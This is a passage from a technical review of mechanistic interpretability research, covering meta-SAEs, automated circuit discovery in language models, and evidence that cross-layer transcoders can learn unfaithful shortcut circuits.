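The main experiment used layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents. Levinson tried nine settings and chose λ = 0.3 and σ² = 1:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Joint training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average correlation between pairs of latents firing (absolute value) | 0.00227 | 7.5% lower |
| Automatic interpretability score (−1 to 1, chance is 0) | 0.230 | 0.248 |
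| Reconstruction error | 0.097 | 9.3% higher |
| Increase in the model's loss when using the reconstruction | 2.5% | 3.1% |

Joint training has modest drawbacks and modest benefits. The interpretability score measures whether a language model can use a latent's description to tell a real example from one with the most active tokens replaced. Joint training gave a higher score in only 51.6% of matched pairs of latents.

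The correlation result may also be smaller than it looks. Levinson trained four more ordinary SAEs, whose average correlation was about 0.00215, lower than the baseline's 0.00227. Unless the measurements differed, the reduction compared with those four is only about 2%. At λ = 1, correlation rose by 2.6–3.8% and reconstruction error by 13–20%. Levinson suggests that such a strong penalty separates directions even when their similarity reflects real structure in the data.

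In the case studies, an ordinary latent fired on two senses of "too", and joint training gave each sense its own latent. The ordinary latent had an interpretability score of 0.727, while the new ones scored 0.681 for "too hot" and 0.174 for "me too". This change replaces a broad latent with narrower ones, whereas splitting a "blue square" latent should produce broader latents for blue and for square. It may be useful, but it is closer to feature splitting than to removing compounds. A more direct test would train a new meta-SAE on each finished dictionary and compare how much of each dictionary the meta-SAE could explain.

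Levinson repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 9B, with SAEs that had not finished training. Only the same setting gave a clear gain, raising the interpretability score by 8.6% on a sample of about 1,000 latents. The effects on correlation were small and mixed. One ordinary latent fired on both edible and browser cookies, and joint training separated the two senses.

Levinson concedes that an Einstein latent may be a good use of space in a dictionary. Penalising compounds makes most sense when someone needs to act on one property without affecting another, as when steering a model's behaviour.

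### Meta-latents and circuits

A meta-SAE relates directions at one place in the model. The link between "Einstein" and "German" doesn't mean that an earlier "German" latent made the Einstein latent fire. Whether a latent fires depends on its encoder vector, which the meta-SAE doesn't receive. The decoder direction determines what later layers could use when the latent fires, but the meta-SAE doesn't show whether they use it.

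In principle, meta-latents could simplify the connections to later latents. Let **u**<sub>k</sub> be the decoder direction of meta-latent *k*, *m*<sub>ik</sub> its activation on latent *i*, and **r**<sub>i</sub> everything in **d**<sub>i</sub> that the meta-latents don't account for. The virtual weight from latent *i* to a later latent with encoder vector **e**<sub>j</sub> is then

$$\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_j = \sum_k m_{ik}\,(\mathbf{u}_k\cdot\mathbf{e}_j) + \mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_j$$

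The weight from a meta-latent to the later latent, **u**<sub>k</sub> · **e**<sub>j</sub>, is the same whichever latent *i* is active. If a later latent responds to anything German, one connection from the "German" meta-latent could summarise hundreds of connections from latents for German people, cities and companies. A shared "of" meta-latent might similarly summarise connections to the latent with 169 upstream connections in the sparsely-connected CLT.

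The remainder could make this grouping unreliable. Suppose the later latent's encoder vector has length 3 and its dot product with the "German" direction is 2. Einstein's activation of 0.21 on that meta-latent then contributes 0.42 to the virtual weight. A remainder of length two-thirds, perpendicular to the "German" direction, could raise or lower the weight by as much as 1.5. Researchers would have to measure the remainder's contribution for each connection, and the meta-SAE experiments on GPT-2 and Gemma did not try this kind of grouping. A feature's direction also drifts from layer to layer, so one set of meta-latents may not fit latents from every layer.

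An alternative is to group units by what they do on particular prompts. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) record how much each input token contributes to a unit's activation, and how much the unit contributes to each likely next token. Two units count as similar only if both sets of numbers are similar, and a clustering algorithm then groups similar units into supernodes. They tested this on neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using questions about state capitals. With 16 clusters, 0.1% of the pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering algorithm applied to the same numbers.

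In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a pipeline automatically grouped 60.2% of the transcoder latents in 100 graphs about capital cities into supernodes and left the rest ungrouped. Shared meta-latents might suggest groups for some of the remaining latents, but those groups would need to be checked against the prompt. For example, if the prompt asks where Einstein was born, the Einstein latent's "German" meta-latent may matter, while its "capital E" meta-latent would group it with latents for elephants and Europe.

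## Finding whole circuits from patterns of activity

With an attribution graph, researchers build a circuit one connection at a time, for one prompt. They can also look for all of a circuit's units at once. Some units behave differently when a model performs a task than when it doesn't, so comparing the model's activity on many examples should identify them. This gives one circuit for the task instead of one for each prompt, and usually takes less compute than estimating every connection. However, it doesn't show how the selected units affect each other.

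### One autoencoder for all attention heads

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, tried this on attention heads, mainly in GPT-2 small. They chose three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already mapped, and wrote 250 positive and 250 negative examples of each:

| Task | Positive example | Negative example |
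| --- | --- | --- |
| Names | "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to" | The same, but Andrej gives the model |
| Years | "The AI war lasted from 2024 to 20" | The same, but ending in "19" |
| Docstrings | Documentation that lists a Python function's arguments in order | The same, with random argument names |

A negative example closely resembles a positive one but has no correct answer. Ideally, it switches off the circuit and leaves the rest of the model's activity unchanged.

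O'Neill and Bui averaged each head's output over the tokens of an example, which gave 144 vectors per example, one for each head. They trained a single SAE on the vectors from ten examples. It had 200 latents, fewer than the 768 dimensions of the vectors, because they wanted to compress the outputs rather than find readable features. They reduced each vector to a code, the index of its most active latent.

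A head's score is the number of codes it produces on positive examples but never on negative ones. For example, a head that produces codes 12, 57 and 90 on positive examples and only 12 on negative ones scores 2. A head that produces only code 31 on every example scores 0. A softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the heads whose shares are above a threshold form the circuit. A second version finds pairs of codes that two heads produce together only on positive examples, and scores each head by how many of the top pairs include one of its codes. O'Neill and Bui call this edge-level identification, but the method doesn't test whether one head influences the other.

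They evaluated the ranking of heads by ROC AUC, the probability that a random head from the known circuit ranks above a random head outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. With the same settings for every task, the results were as follows:

| Task | Single heads | Best of three earlier methods | Pairs of heads | Best of three earlier methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names | 0.853 | 0.797 | 0.840 | 0.836 |
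| Years | 0.832 | 0.811 | 0.856 | 0.812 |
| Docstrings | 0.915 | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.972 |

A good ranking can still give a circuit with many extra heads. Precision is the share of selected heads that belong to the known circuit, and recall is the share of the known circuit's heads that the method selects. For the name task, the method selected 40 heads, but the known circuit has 26, so precision could be at most 65% even with perfect recall. For the year task it selected 29 heads against 9, which limits precision to 31%. These circuits also used the threshold that best matched the known answer, which nobody would have for a new task. (The best threshold was about the same for both tasks, so it may carry over to others.)

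The extra heads aren't necessarily mistakes, because hand-mapped circuits can be incomplete. The method also found heads that lower the logit of the correct name. One earlier method found these heads only when its threshold was so loose that it also included many irrelevant ones. The new method takes seconds, while that earlier method takes hours.

The SAE's contribution is less clear. O'Neill and Bui also ranked heads by how much their average output differed between positive and negative examples. With ten examples, this did worse than the SAE, but with about 500 it reached an ROC AUC of roughly 0.80–0.85 on the name and year tasks, close to the SAE's scores. On docstrings, more examples made it worse. So for two of the three tasks, the contrast between positive and negative examples seems to provide most of the information.

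The choice of examples therefore matters. A researcher has to know in advance which behaviour to study, and write negative examples that disable it while changing little else. When O'Neill and Bui used unrelated sentences as the negative examples for the year task, the ranking became considerably worse. The method also misses any head that behaves the same way on both kinds of example, even if the task depends on it. For instance, the name task requires recognising names, but the model does this on the negative examples too.

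The method identifies which heads belong to a circuit but not how they work together. The codes have no labels, averaging over tokens discards where in the prompt each head acted, and the method leaves out MLPs. O'Neill and Bui's circuit diagrams connect every selected head in one layer to every selected head in the next. For the year task, the method selected several heads in layers 10 and 11, where earlier work had found that MLPs do the computation. In a separate analysis, the SAE's activations separated prompts almost perfectly by century but only loosely by year, although the task depends on the year.

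### Latents that fire together

A more ambitious version would train a second dictionary on the activations of latents from several layers, so that each of its units represented a set of latents that fire together. There seems to be little or no published work of this kind. Crosscoders cover several layers, but their input is the model's own activations rather than the latents of existing SAEs. One obstacle is the size of the input. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so with an SAE of about 16,000 latents after each one, the second dictionary's input would have about 426,000 dimensions.

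The closest existing work clusters latents by how often they fire together. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) finds "feature families" within one SAE, in which a general parent latent fires with each of several specific child latents that rarely fire with each other. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) counts how often latents fire in the same stretch of text across 50,000 documents, and finds that latents for code and mathematics form a cluster whose members also lie close together in activation space.

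*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) covers every layer of models trained on gene activity in single cells, but clusters each layer separately. In an 18-layer model, it finds 141 groups of latents, 6 to 12 per layer, that contain nearly all the living latents and have clear biological themes. Linking these groups into a circuit would be hard, because 98.2% of the latents in the first layer had a similar decoder direction in no more than three layers. The study also found little information about which genes control which.

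Latents can fire together without affecting each other because something else may drive both. Suppose a latent for Python code has an activation of 3 and directly activates a later latent for indentation, to 3, and a latent for the word "self" a few layers after that, to 6. The indentation and "self" latents fire together even though the first has no connection to the second.

| Latent removed | Indentation latent | "Self" latent |
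| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 6 |
| Python code | 0 | 0 |
| Indentation | 0 | 6 |

Across a corpus, the indentation latent could predict the "self" latent perfectly, even though removing the indentation latent has no effect. Training a dictionary on these activations would favor putting all three latents into one unit, which wouldn't show which latents affect the others. Like the TWERA correction to virtual weights, the dictionary would also tend to miss inhibition.

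### Masks over a few SAEs

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from a research training programme, selects latents by their joint effect on the output instead of by when they fire. The researchers placed four SAEs in the residual stream of Gemma 9B, about ten layers apart, and learned a mask *m* with a value of 0 or 1 for each latent at each position in the prompt:

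$$\tilde z = m\,z + (1-m)\,\bar z$$

Here *z* is the latent's activation and *z̄* is its average at that position over many prompts. The mask is trained to keep few latents while preserving the full model's difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. The mask values start between 0 and 1, and training gradually pushes each one to 0 or 1.

A mask can account for how latents work together. If either of two latents is enough to produce the answer, removing one at a time changes nothing, so a method that scores latents separately may discard both. A mask trained on all the latents at once has to keep one of them.

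The researchers also left out error nodes, which can make a worse SAE appear to give a smaller circuit because more of the information bypasses the latents. They could do this because errors from four SAEs accumulate much less than errors from SAEs on every sublayer.

On the tasks tested, masks recovered more of the model's performance with fewer latents than integrated gradients, the scoring method behind sparse feature circuits. One circuit kept 95% of the performance with fewer than 20 latents. The advantage was small for subject-verb agreement but large for predicting the output of Python code, where integrated gradients never recovered half the performance on one task.

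In that task, the prompt defines a dictionary of names and ages and then looks up a name. If the name isn't there, Python prints an error message that begins with "Traceback". The circuit relied on latents that fire when a token has appeared before, which suggested that the model might make a mistake when a name appeared in the dictionary but wasn't a key. To test this, the researchers swapped the names and ages, so that looking up "Ethan" should produce an error. The model instead gave a 66% probability to "1", the first digit of Ethan's age, and only 8% to "Traceback". The researchers had used the circuit to correctly predict a mistake on a new kind of input, which is better evidence for the circuit than a high score on the prompts used to find it.

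The main objection is that skipping layers hides where and how the model computes things. A single SAE just before the output could reproduce most of the model's behaviour but would reveal almost nothing about how the model produced it. The researchers accept that their method shows which representations matter, not how or when the model computed them. A name that enters early and is needed only at the end must have a latent in all four SAEs, even if nothing happens to it in between, so the circuit for the name task needed many latents and was hard to analyse.

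### A circuit for in-context learning

In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model answers "slow". Earlier researchers had found that the average residual stream at the arrow tokens contains a task vector. Adding this vector to a prompt with no examples makes the model perform the task. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) looked for the latents behind this behavior in Gemma 1 2B, using SAEs on the residual stream and attention outputs and transcoders for the MLPs.

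Passing a task vector through an SAE activated more than ten latents, most of them irrelevant, partly because a task vector is an average over many prompts, unlike the vectors the SAE was trained on. The researchers instead treated the latents' activations as adjustable weights. They started from the SAE's values and trained the weights to make the model perform the task without examples, with an L1 penalty to remove unnecessary latents. This removed about 70% of the latents without weakening the vector's effect.

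Some of the remaining latents, the task-execution latents, fire just before the model has to complete the task. An antonym latent, for example, fires on "and" in "hot and cold", before the second word appears. On the example prompts, about 90% of these latents' total activation was on the arrows. Adding one of these latents to a prompt usually helped with only one task or a few similar ones.

To find what activates them, Kharlapenko and colleagues adapted sparse feature circuits. They gave each latent a separate node for each type of token (input, arrow, output and so on) and added up its effects over all tokens of that type. This produces one circuit for prompts with different words in the same roles. They also measured the loss on every example in the prompt after the first, because measuring it only on the final answer gave too much weight to copying.

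The circuits also contained task-detection latents, which fire when an example of the task has just been completed. About 97% of their activation was on output tokens such as "cold". Ablating them while holding attention patterns fixed substantially reduced the activation of the matching task-execution latents in every task except naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. This is evidence that the detection latents affect the execution latents, rather than merely being active on the same prompts.

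The circuit is far from complete. It covers only layers 10 to 17 of 18, partly because the estimated effects were less accurate in earlier layers. On average, 500 nodes recovered only about 60% of the performance. The explanation with two kinds of latent is much simpler than the circuit it summarises.

### Regression between latents

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, select connections without any interventions. They run the model once on each input, save the activations, and predict the latents at each location from those at an earlier one:

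$$\min_A\; \|Z_{\text{later}} - A^{\top} Z_{\text{earlier}}\|^2 + \lambda\|A\|_1$$

Each *Z* holds the activations of all latents at one location across all inputs. The L1 penalty sets most entries of *A* to zero, and the rest become edges. Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman had fitted a similar map across MLPs in 2023, but Yin and colleagues also tested the approach on networks with known circuits.

In 17 such tests, the method made an average of 3.16 errors per circuit, counting both missing and extra edges. Attribution patching with integrated gradients made 2.98, but took 49 seconds per test, compared with 16 for the method. But these tests used components of the model rather than SAE latents, for which nobody knows the correct circuit. A regression can also draw a wrong edge, as in the Python example, from the indentation latent to the "self" latent.

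Yin and colleagues applied the method to SAE latents in GPT-2 small, using sentences from linguistics publications. Some edges looked reasonable, such as a chain of latents for "-self" words from layer 8 to layer 12. But the layer-12 latent also had an edge from a latent for hunger and thirst. They consider this a spurious correlation, probably because the two often occur in the same sentence. They describe the edges as a sparse summary of dependencies and warn against reading their weights as exact causal effects.

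They also repeated the experiment with the biased profession classifier, using regression to find the latents that predict its label and then removing the gender-related ones by hand. On Pythia-70M, accuracy on profession was 90.5%, compared with 88.5% for sparse feature circuits, and the computation took 37 seconds instead of 258. On Gemma 2 9B, accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 77.1%, and the computation took 107 seconds instead of 908. However, this version ranks latents at a single layer, so it finds useful latents rather than a circuit. A simple probe on SAE latents reached 95.0% on the Gemma model, but retraining the classifier after removing the gender latents raised the regression method's accuracy to 96.9%.

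### Grouping and labelling nodes automatically

After a method selects the nodes, someone still has to group them into supernodes and name the groups, which can take one or two hours per attribution graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses GPT-5 mini for this. The model first describes each latent from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential latents, assigns the rest in batches, and makes a final pass to merge or drop groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 latents.

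The study compared the pipeline's results with 15 human-annotated graphs for Gemma 2 2B. In one test, a language model received a description of a group and had to pick its member from ten latents. It succeeded 81% of the time with the groups the pipeline made from only the top 50 latents, and 67% with the human ones. In another test, it had to pick out the texts that activated a group's latents, and it scored 82% with both kinds of group. The first test probably favours the pipeline, because it uses the same sort of descriptions that the pipeline groups by, whereas people also consider a latent's role on the prompt.

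For 97 of 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the pipeline found a group for the intermediate step, which is Texas in this example. Suppressing these groups generally lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activation raised it. But the pipeline ignores the graph's edges and each latent's layer and position in the prompt. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

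Arora and colleagues group neurons by their effects on particular prompts, and they also use those effects to label the groups. The texts that most strongly activate a neuron aren't always enough to label it, because after the first three layers its activation often depends on tokens more than eight places back. One language model proposes several descriptions of each group, and another predicts the group's inputs and effects from each description. For groups in the capitals task, the average correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for effects on the output. With human labels, it was 0.78 and 0.65. The system keeps whichever description scores best, so some of its advantage on effects comes from having several attempts.

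### Consistency and specificity

A circuit for a task should contain roughly the same units across examples and differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured both properties on six tasks, including addition, the name task and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit by attribution and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. Units that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task circuit. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. To measure specificity, they compared how much accuracy on a task dropped when they ablated its own circuit with how much it dropped when they ablated each of the other tasks' circuits.

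With attention heads and whole MLPs as units, the median consistency was 88.6%, but ablating another task's circuit did only 0.7 percentage points less damage than ablating the task's own. With individual MLP neurons as units, this difference rose to 29.4 points, but consistency fell to 3.9%.

One might hope that SAE latents would have both properties. Li and Subramani tested this on Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs on the residual stream after every layer:

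| Units | Consistency | Extra damage from ablating the task's own circuit (% of original accuracy) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2 |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7 |
| SAE latents | 17.3% on average | 28.3 |

The latents were about as specific as the neurons and only slightly more consistent. Most of the improvement came from addition, where consistency was 41% with latents and 4% with neurons. SAEs with four times as many latents gave similar consistency on the three tasks tested, so dictionary size doesn't seem to matter much in this range.

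The name task shows why a circuit based on shared latents can miss the mechanism. Ablating the 256 latents that appeared in at least half of the task's examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top latents reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between examples. A group of latents (a supernode) might play the same role in every example even if no single latent does, so counting supernodes instead of latents could give a higher consistency.

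The attribution method also affects which units are included in a circuit. Li and Subramani found circuits of heads and MLPs with both integrated gradients and a method that calculates gradients by different rules. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared only 23% of their combined units. Circuits for two different tasks, both found with integrated gradients, shared 56%.

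## When the extracted circuit is not the model's own

Researchers usually extract circuits from a replacement for the model or a pruned version of it, which may produce the same output by a different procedure, just as two programs can sort a list in different ways. Comparing outputs therefore doesn't show whether it works the same way as the model. A replacement matches the model's output if it gives the same answers on ordinary text. It matches under intervention if changing something partway through, such as removing a feature, has the same effects in both. It is faithful if it reaches the answer through the same intermediate steps.

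The earlier example with two MLPs shows how a replacement can meet some of these standards but not others. The first MLP responds to **u**, the embedding of "Copenhagen", by writing 2**d**, and the second responds to that by writing 3**d**, but the CLT's single latent writes both outputs directly from **u**. If the first MLP's output is proportional to **u**, the second output changes as follows:

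| Change | Second output in the model | Second output in the CLT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3**d** | 3**d** |
| Double **u** | 6**d** | 6**d** |
| Remove **d** before the second MLP reads it | 0 | 3**d** |

The CLT gives the right output and responds correctly to a change in **u**. It fails only when the change affects the step it left out, so interventions can expose an unfaithful replacement, but they will miss the problem if they don't affect the omitted step.

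Pruning can also produce circuits that the original model doesn't really contain. Researchers have found that circuits selected by masks can perform well on image tasks even in a network with random weights. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that pruning weight-sparse language models can have the same problem.

### Testing attribution graphs on the original model

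An attribution graph describes a replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph's predictions by changing latents in the original model. This takes care with a CLT because each latent writes to several layers. If what a latent writes at layer 2 helps cause what it writes at layer 3, adding both to a running model counts the effect twice. To avoid this, they calculated the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, held the MLPs in that range at those values, and let the later MLPs respond. They kept the attention patterns fixed throughout.

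On the problem 36 + 59, researchers reversed the sign of Haiku's latents for a number ending in 6. As the graph predicted, this suppressed the latents that compute the sum's last digit but left those for its approximate size mostly unchanged. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

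Part of the agreement between graphs and interventions is nearly automatic. Suppose a graph has edges from latent A to latent B, from B to C, and from C to the answer. With attention fixed, A's direct effect on B follows from simple arithmetic on A's decoder vectors and B's encoder vector, so suppressing A lowers B almost regardless of how the model works. Testing whether the change in B then affects C and the answer is more informative.

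In broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later latents with the influence the graphs assigned. The Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two sets of values, was 0.72. This is fairly good, but the comparison doesn't distinguish positive from negative effects, and some of the agreement may come from direct edges.

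A stricter test compared the effects of making the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. (At a cosine similarity of 0.8, even a prediction scaled as well as possible misses 36% of the squared size of the change.) Over further layers, the predicted direction got gradually worse, but the predicted size could become badly wrong, perhaps because the local replacement model keeps the normalisation factors fixed. Larger dictionaries were slightly worse on direction and much worse on size.

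PLTs had cosine similarities close to the CLT's. One layer after the change, their squared error was lower than the CLT's, but in the largest dictionaries it grew slightly faster over the next several layers. Both kinds of transcoder make much better predictions a few layers after a change than many layers after it.

The case studies are easier tests to pass. The researchers usually changed whole supernodes and used the range of layers with the largest effect. They often had to push latents to negative multiples of their normal activations before the answer changed meaningfully. They describe this validation as very coarse.

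They also give an example of a step that a CLT may hide. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", PLTs show Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other in a chain. The CLT graph doesn't show any of these interactions. If the original model works this way, the CLT is unfaithful, but we don't know the model's true circuit. Toy models avoid this problem because researchers can build them to follow known steps.

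### A transcoder that memorises

Even a transcoder for a single layer can use a different mechanism from the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a network that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two neurons per input:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on sparse random inputs learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with the first three inputs equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The transcoder learned an extra latent that fires on this example and writes the whole answer. Using one active latent instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty, but the original network does not treat this example specially.

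For instance, suppose the extra latent's activation is ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub> − 2), and it writes that amount to each of the first three outputs. Ignoring the other latents, we get:

| First three inputs | Original network | Extra latent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

The latent is exactly right on the repeated example, but it makes every output depend on all three inputs. Olah found that latents like this appear when the example is common enough and the sparsity penalty is strong enough. Ordinary text also contains many repeated passages, so transcoders for language models may have such latents too. They would be hard to recognise because language models themselves memorise passages, and a faithful transcoder should reproduce that memorisation.

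### A CLT that skips a step

Olah argues that a per-layer transcoder can't diverge far from the original model, because it has to predict the correct result after each layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also has to predict every MLP's output, but it doesn't have to compute the later outputs from the earlier ones.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, showed where this can lead. They built a network with two MLP layers that computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where each input is either 1 or −1. XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the whole expression is true when *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. They set the weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

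$$\begin{aligned} e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1) \end{aligned}$$

If *a* and *b* differ, one of *e* and *f* is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons *g* and *h* do the same for *c* and *d*. The second layer has one neuron, which fires only if both pairs differ:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

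Here are the values for one true input and one false one:

| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | *e* | *f* | *g* | *h* | *i* | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | True |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |

The inputs and the neurons each have their own direction in the residual stream, so nothing is in superposition.

The researchers trained CLTs and PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents per layer. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Only eight of its first-layer latents fired, and together they acted as a lookup table. Four corresponded to the four inputs that make the expression true, and directly set both the first layer's outputs and the final answer. Each of the other four fired when a pair was equal and canceled the outputs that should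 then be zero.

The PLT also reconstructed everything but kept both steps. Its second-layer latents read only *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, and fired only when the expression was true, like the original neuron.

The difference appears if we erase *e* and *h* between the two layers on the true input in the table. The original network's second neuron then computes ReLU(0 − 1), which is 0, so the answer becomes false. The CLT still gives an *i* of 1, because its latents computed that value directly from *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. So although the CLT matches the network's output on every possible input, it gets the circuit wrong.

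Lange and colleagues distinguish this omission from the useful merging of duplicates that CLTs were designed for. Under their test, if the earlier layer writes in a direction largely perpendicular to the later layer's, it has computed a separate feature that the circuit should include. In the Copenhagen example, the omitted step only produces more of the same feature, whereas in the XOR network it determines the answer.

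### Why extra decoders are cheap

The CLT's loss rewards accurate reconstruction and few active latents, but doesn't directly reward keeping the model's steps. On a true input, the lookup table needs only one active latent, while following the model's steps takes at least one in each layer.

Sparsity does little to discourage shortcuts in a CLT, even though a shallow network usually needs more units than a deep one to do the same task. The CLT needs latents in the first layer anyway, and once a latent is active, writing to later layers adds little or no penalty. TopK limits only the number of active latents, so extra decoders don't count. JumpReLU CLTs also penalize the length of a latent's decoder vectors, but these are concatenated into one vector before its length is measured, so four decoders of norm 1 have a joint norm of √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2, not 4.

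The tanh in Anthropic's penalty makes them cheaper still. With an activation of 1 and both constants set to 1, the costs are:

| Latents used | Penalty |
| --- | --- |
| One latent with one decoder | tanh(1) = 0.76 |
| One latent with four decoders | tanh(2) = 0.96 |
| Four latents with one decoder each | 4 × tanh(1) = 3.05 |

Having one latent write to three more layers adds 0.20 to the penalty, while using a separate latent for each of those layers adds 2.29. The lower penalty for sharing a latent is desirable when the four outputs represent one feature, but it is just as low when they represent successive steps of a computation.

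The toy model may exaggerate the danger, because a table for 16 inputs is easy to learn. Language models receive far more varied inputs, so a complete lookup table may be impossible, and a CLT may have to keep more of the intermediate steps.

### Signs of shortcuts in language models

If CLTs take shortcuts in real models, they should rely more on early latents. Lange and colleagues trained a JumpReLU CLT on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer and a target of about 12–15 active in each. Layer 0 often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. To check whether layer 0 simply needs more active latents, they trained PLTs in a matching setup, summing the losses across layers. The PLTs had similar numbers of active latents at every layer.

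In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later trained CLTs for a larger model, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Their method keeps the 360 highest-scoring latents on each token across all layers, so training determines how many each layer gets. The number peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, where reconstruction is hardest. A JumpReLU CLT peaked at the same layer, so concentration in the first layer is not a general property of CLTs.

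But the early layers still got more active latents than expected, given how easy the first few layers are to reconstruct. Layer 3 got 13.8, while the last layer got only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to lightly penalized decoders, which let early latents produce part of the later layers' output. However, an early latent may write to later layers because its feature persists or because the CLT is skipping a step in the model's computation, and the number of active latents doesn't show which.

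Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using an existing CLT and existing PLTs on a few dozen prompts. For each graph, they added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer. With PLTs, the total grew roughly in proportion to depth. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1.

The difference is striking, but even a faithful CLT would shift credit towards earlier layers. A CLT graph assigns everything a latent writes to the layer where the latent reads, even if much of the writing happens 20 layers later. If a feature appears early and persists, merging its duplicates moves its contribution to the layer where it first appears. The two dictionaries also came from different projects, so the CLT design may not be the only cause of the difference.

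### The MIT licence

One case study shows how the choice of transcoder can change the explanation of a behaviour. The MIT licence, a standard software licence, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Given the text up to "or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability. Lange and colleagues asked whether the model only recalls the licence or also uses general knowledge of grammar.

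The PLT graph suggests that it does both. One supernode promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". Another fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Together they favour "sell". The graph also has direct connections from words in the licence to the "sell" supernode, and these connections may represent memorisation.

The CLT graph also has a latent for forms of "sell", but the researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense supernode. Most of the important latents connect directly to latents in layers 0 and 1 that either identify particular tokens or fire almost everywhere, so the circuit looks like pure recall.

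Lange and colleagues then tested whether the present-tense latents were specific to the licence. The latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Multiplying their activations by −0.7 made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". On a licence the researchers had made up, the same change also shifted the predictions to words such as "publishing" and "licensing".

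The new prompts are good evidence that the latents represent something more general than the licence. The steering result is less informative about the circuit, because the latents are in layers 22 and 25 of a 26-layer model and promote present-tense verbs directly. Suppressing them should favour other verb forms even if the model never computes "present-tense verb" as a separate step.

It is still unclear which graph is right. The model may recall the licence by a shallow route, and the intermediate step may be an artefact of the PLTs. But the licence is common in online text, and frequent repetition is the condition under which Olah's transcoder memorised something that the original network had not. A more direct test would be to remove the present-tense information between layers of the original model and see whether the prediction changes. Lange and colleagues recommend this kind of test,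 but in this work they used it only on the XOR network.

### Two objections

A reader of an early version of the work suggested giving the toy network inputs other than 1 and −1. If the CLT is unfaithful, it should fail on some of them, and one could check whether the PLT does better. For example, with *a* = 2, *b* = −2 and *c* = *d* = 1, the original network computes *e* = 3 and *i* = 2. The second neuron fires even though *c* and *d* are equal, because *e* alone is enough to pass the threshold. A lookup table learned from the ordinary inputs would probably not reproduce this.

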